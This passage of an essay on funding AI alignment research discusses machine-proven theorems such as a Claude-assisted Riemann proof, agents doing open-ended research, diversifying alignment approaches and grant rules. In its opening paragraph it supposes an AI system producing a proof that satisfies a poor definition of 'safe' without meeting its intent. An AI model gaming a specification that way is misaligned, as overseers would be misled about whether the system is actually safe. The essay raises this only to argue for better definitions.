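The Riemann hypothesis was well suited to a machine because people had already stated it precisely. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the statement Alpöge proved was identical to the definition already in Mathlib, and that the checkers used two separate tools to make sure he hadn't substituted an easier one. No library contains a definition of an aligned AI system. If theorists supplied a poor one, an AI system might find a valid proof that met the definition but not its intent. For instance, if "safe"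 meant never causing harm, a program that did nothing would be provably safe.

If AI systems make proofs easy to produce, they could also help theorists find better definitions. Before building on a definition, theorists could ask an AI system to derive absurd consequences from it. Soares and his colleagues tested their candidate goals by hand in 2015, but an AI system might test hundreds in a week. People would still have to recognise a consequence as absurd, but that is usually easier than thinking of it.

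Claude had human help even though the problem was well posed. Alpöge worked with it for about six weeks and steered the search towards certain approaches, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He said that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that he was publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (quoted in Mint). Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. At 50 lines to a page, that is about 1,500 pages instead of nearly 350,000.

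Whether alignment researchers need to understand such a proof depends on what they want from it. If a theorem guarantees that a training method is safe under five conditions, an engineer has to check those conditions and can leave the proof to Lean. But many theorists want to know why a system would be safe, so they can tell what happens when a condition is only roughly true, and they can't learn that from a certified proof that nobody understands.

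Agents do worse when no checker exists. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI research papers. The agents did all the engineering alone, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, one would expect these agents to do worse than the automated alignment researchers, which succeeded with benchmarks to guide them.

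AI systems may soon match human experts in research taste too, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 did so, but the tests used tasks with verifiable answers, and it is unclear whether that taste extends to problems without them. For now, human theorists are needed mostly to choose definitions and assess results, and less to prove theorems. But they probably learned to judge results partly by proving theorems themselves. If a funder stopped training theorists because machines can do proofs, there might later be nobody able to judge whether the machines had proved the right thing.

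### Concentration or variety

A natural response to a deadline is to put everyone on the most promising approach. Kitcher's formula for dividing 100 chemists between two methods supports this, if a quarter of the time is treated like a quarter of the people. In the earlier example, 43 chemists should work on the weaker method. With a quarter of the time, only 22 should, and with less than about a seventh of it, none should. This is because the first years of work on the better method are worth more than anything the weaker method could achieve in so short a time.

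The usual reply is that an alignment failure may be irreversible. In ordinary science, researchers can try their favourite theory and turn to the next best one if it fails, as ulcer researchers eventually did. If an alignment failure can't be undone, the second approach must be ready before the first one fails.

If a disaster is twice as bad, preventing it is worth twice as much, but the division of effort that makes it least likely stays the same. Variety is valuable because there may be no second try, and it helps only if the approaches fail for different reasons. Two methods that each work 60 per cent of the time give an 84 per cent chance that at least one works if their failures are independent, but only 60 per cent if both depend on the same assumption and always fail together. Ten teams improving RLHF therefore add much less variety than ten teams working on unrelated methods, because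 they all rely on people being able to judge a model's answers.

Second, developers have to use the method that works. If they have two methods and pick one at random because they can't tell which is sound, their chance of success is back to 60 per cent. They don't have to choose if the methods can be combined, for example by training a system with one and monitoring it with the other. Otherwise, someone has to show which method is sound before the system is dangerous, and theorists could help with that even if they have no method of their own.

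The argument from irreversibility is a good reason to start a second approach early, but not a reason to choose a theory that will take a long time to develop. If the deadline is five years away, an unpopular experimental programme that rests on different assumptions would add variety and have a chance of finishing in time.

### Rules for grants

Long grants to a few theorists are a small expense compared with the harm of misjudging the deadline. If a theorist costs $200,000 a year, twenty of them cost $40 million over ten years, roughly what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. In the 5-year case, most of that money is wasted. A series of two-year grants wouldn't avoid the waste, and it would bring back the pressure for quick results.

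Funders should also be slow to cancel existing grants when forecasts change. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as moving his median forecast for AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. A funder who reacted to every such change would stop and restart the same programmes, and lose the specialists in between. Funders would do better to use new forecasts when making new grants, and to review existing grants on fixed dates.

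The milestones for those reviews should specify an assumption that the theorist hopes to remove, or a decision that a result would change, rather than a number of papers. For Kosoy's agenda, one milestone might be a guarantee that no longer requires a perfectly reliable adviser. Automated proof makes such milestones easier to test. If a theorist says that the whole agenda depends on a certain theorem, the funder can pay for an AI system to try to prove or disprove it. If the theorem is false, the agenda needs a new direction. If it is true but nobody can say what a developer should do differently, the funder has a strong reason to stop. If the AI system can neither prove nor disprove it, the funder learns little, since the theorem may only be hard.

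Stopping early carries the same risk as in the example of the hundred unpopular programmes. A funder may also have to stop funding a promising theory because it needs ten more years and the evidence for a five-year deadline has become overwhelming. Its theorists could then check the work of automated researchers, which few other people are trained to do.

AI companies are better placed to run experiments because they have the newest models. The Indian Express reports that the models METR linked to the acceleration at Anthropic were all unreleased. Independent funders can wait longer for results and don't have a product to launch. So it makes sense for companies to do most of the experiments and for independent funders to pay for most of the slow theoretical work.

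Companies and outsiders shouldn't specialise completely. If only companies ran experiments, outsiders would have to take their word for the results. This is already a problem with METR's report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, according to Rodriguez. If only outsiders worked on theory, no engineer at a company might understand a new result well enough to apply it before the deadline. Theorists outside the companies also need good models now that compute can do some of their work. Alpöge had the advantage of working for the company that makes Claude, and companies could offer independent alignment theorists the same access to their models.
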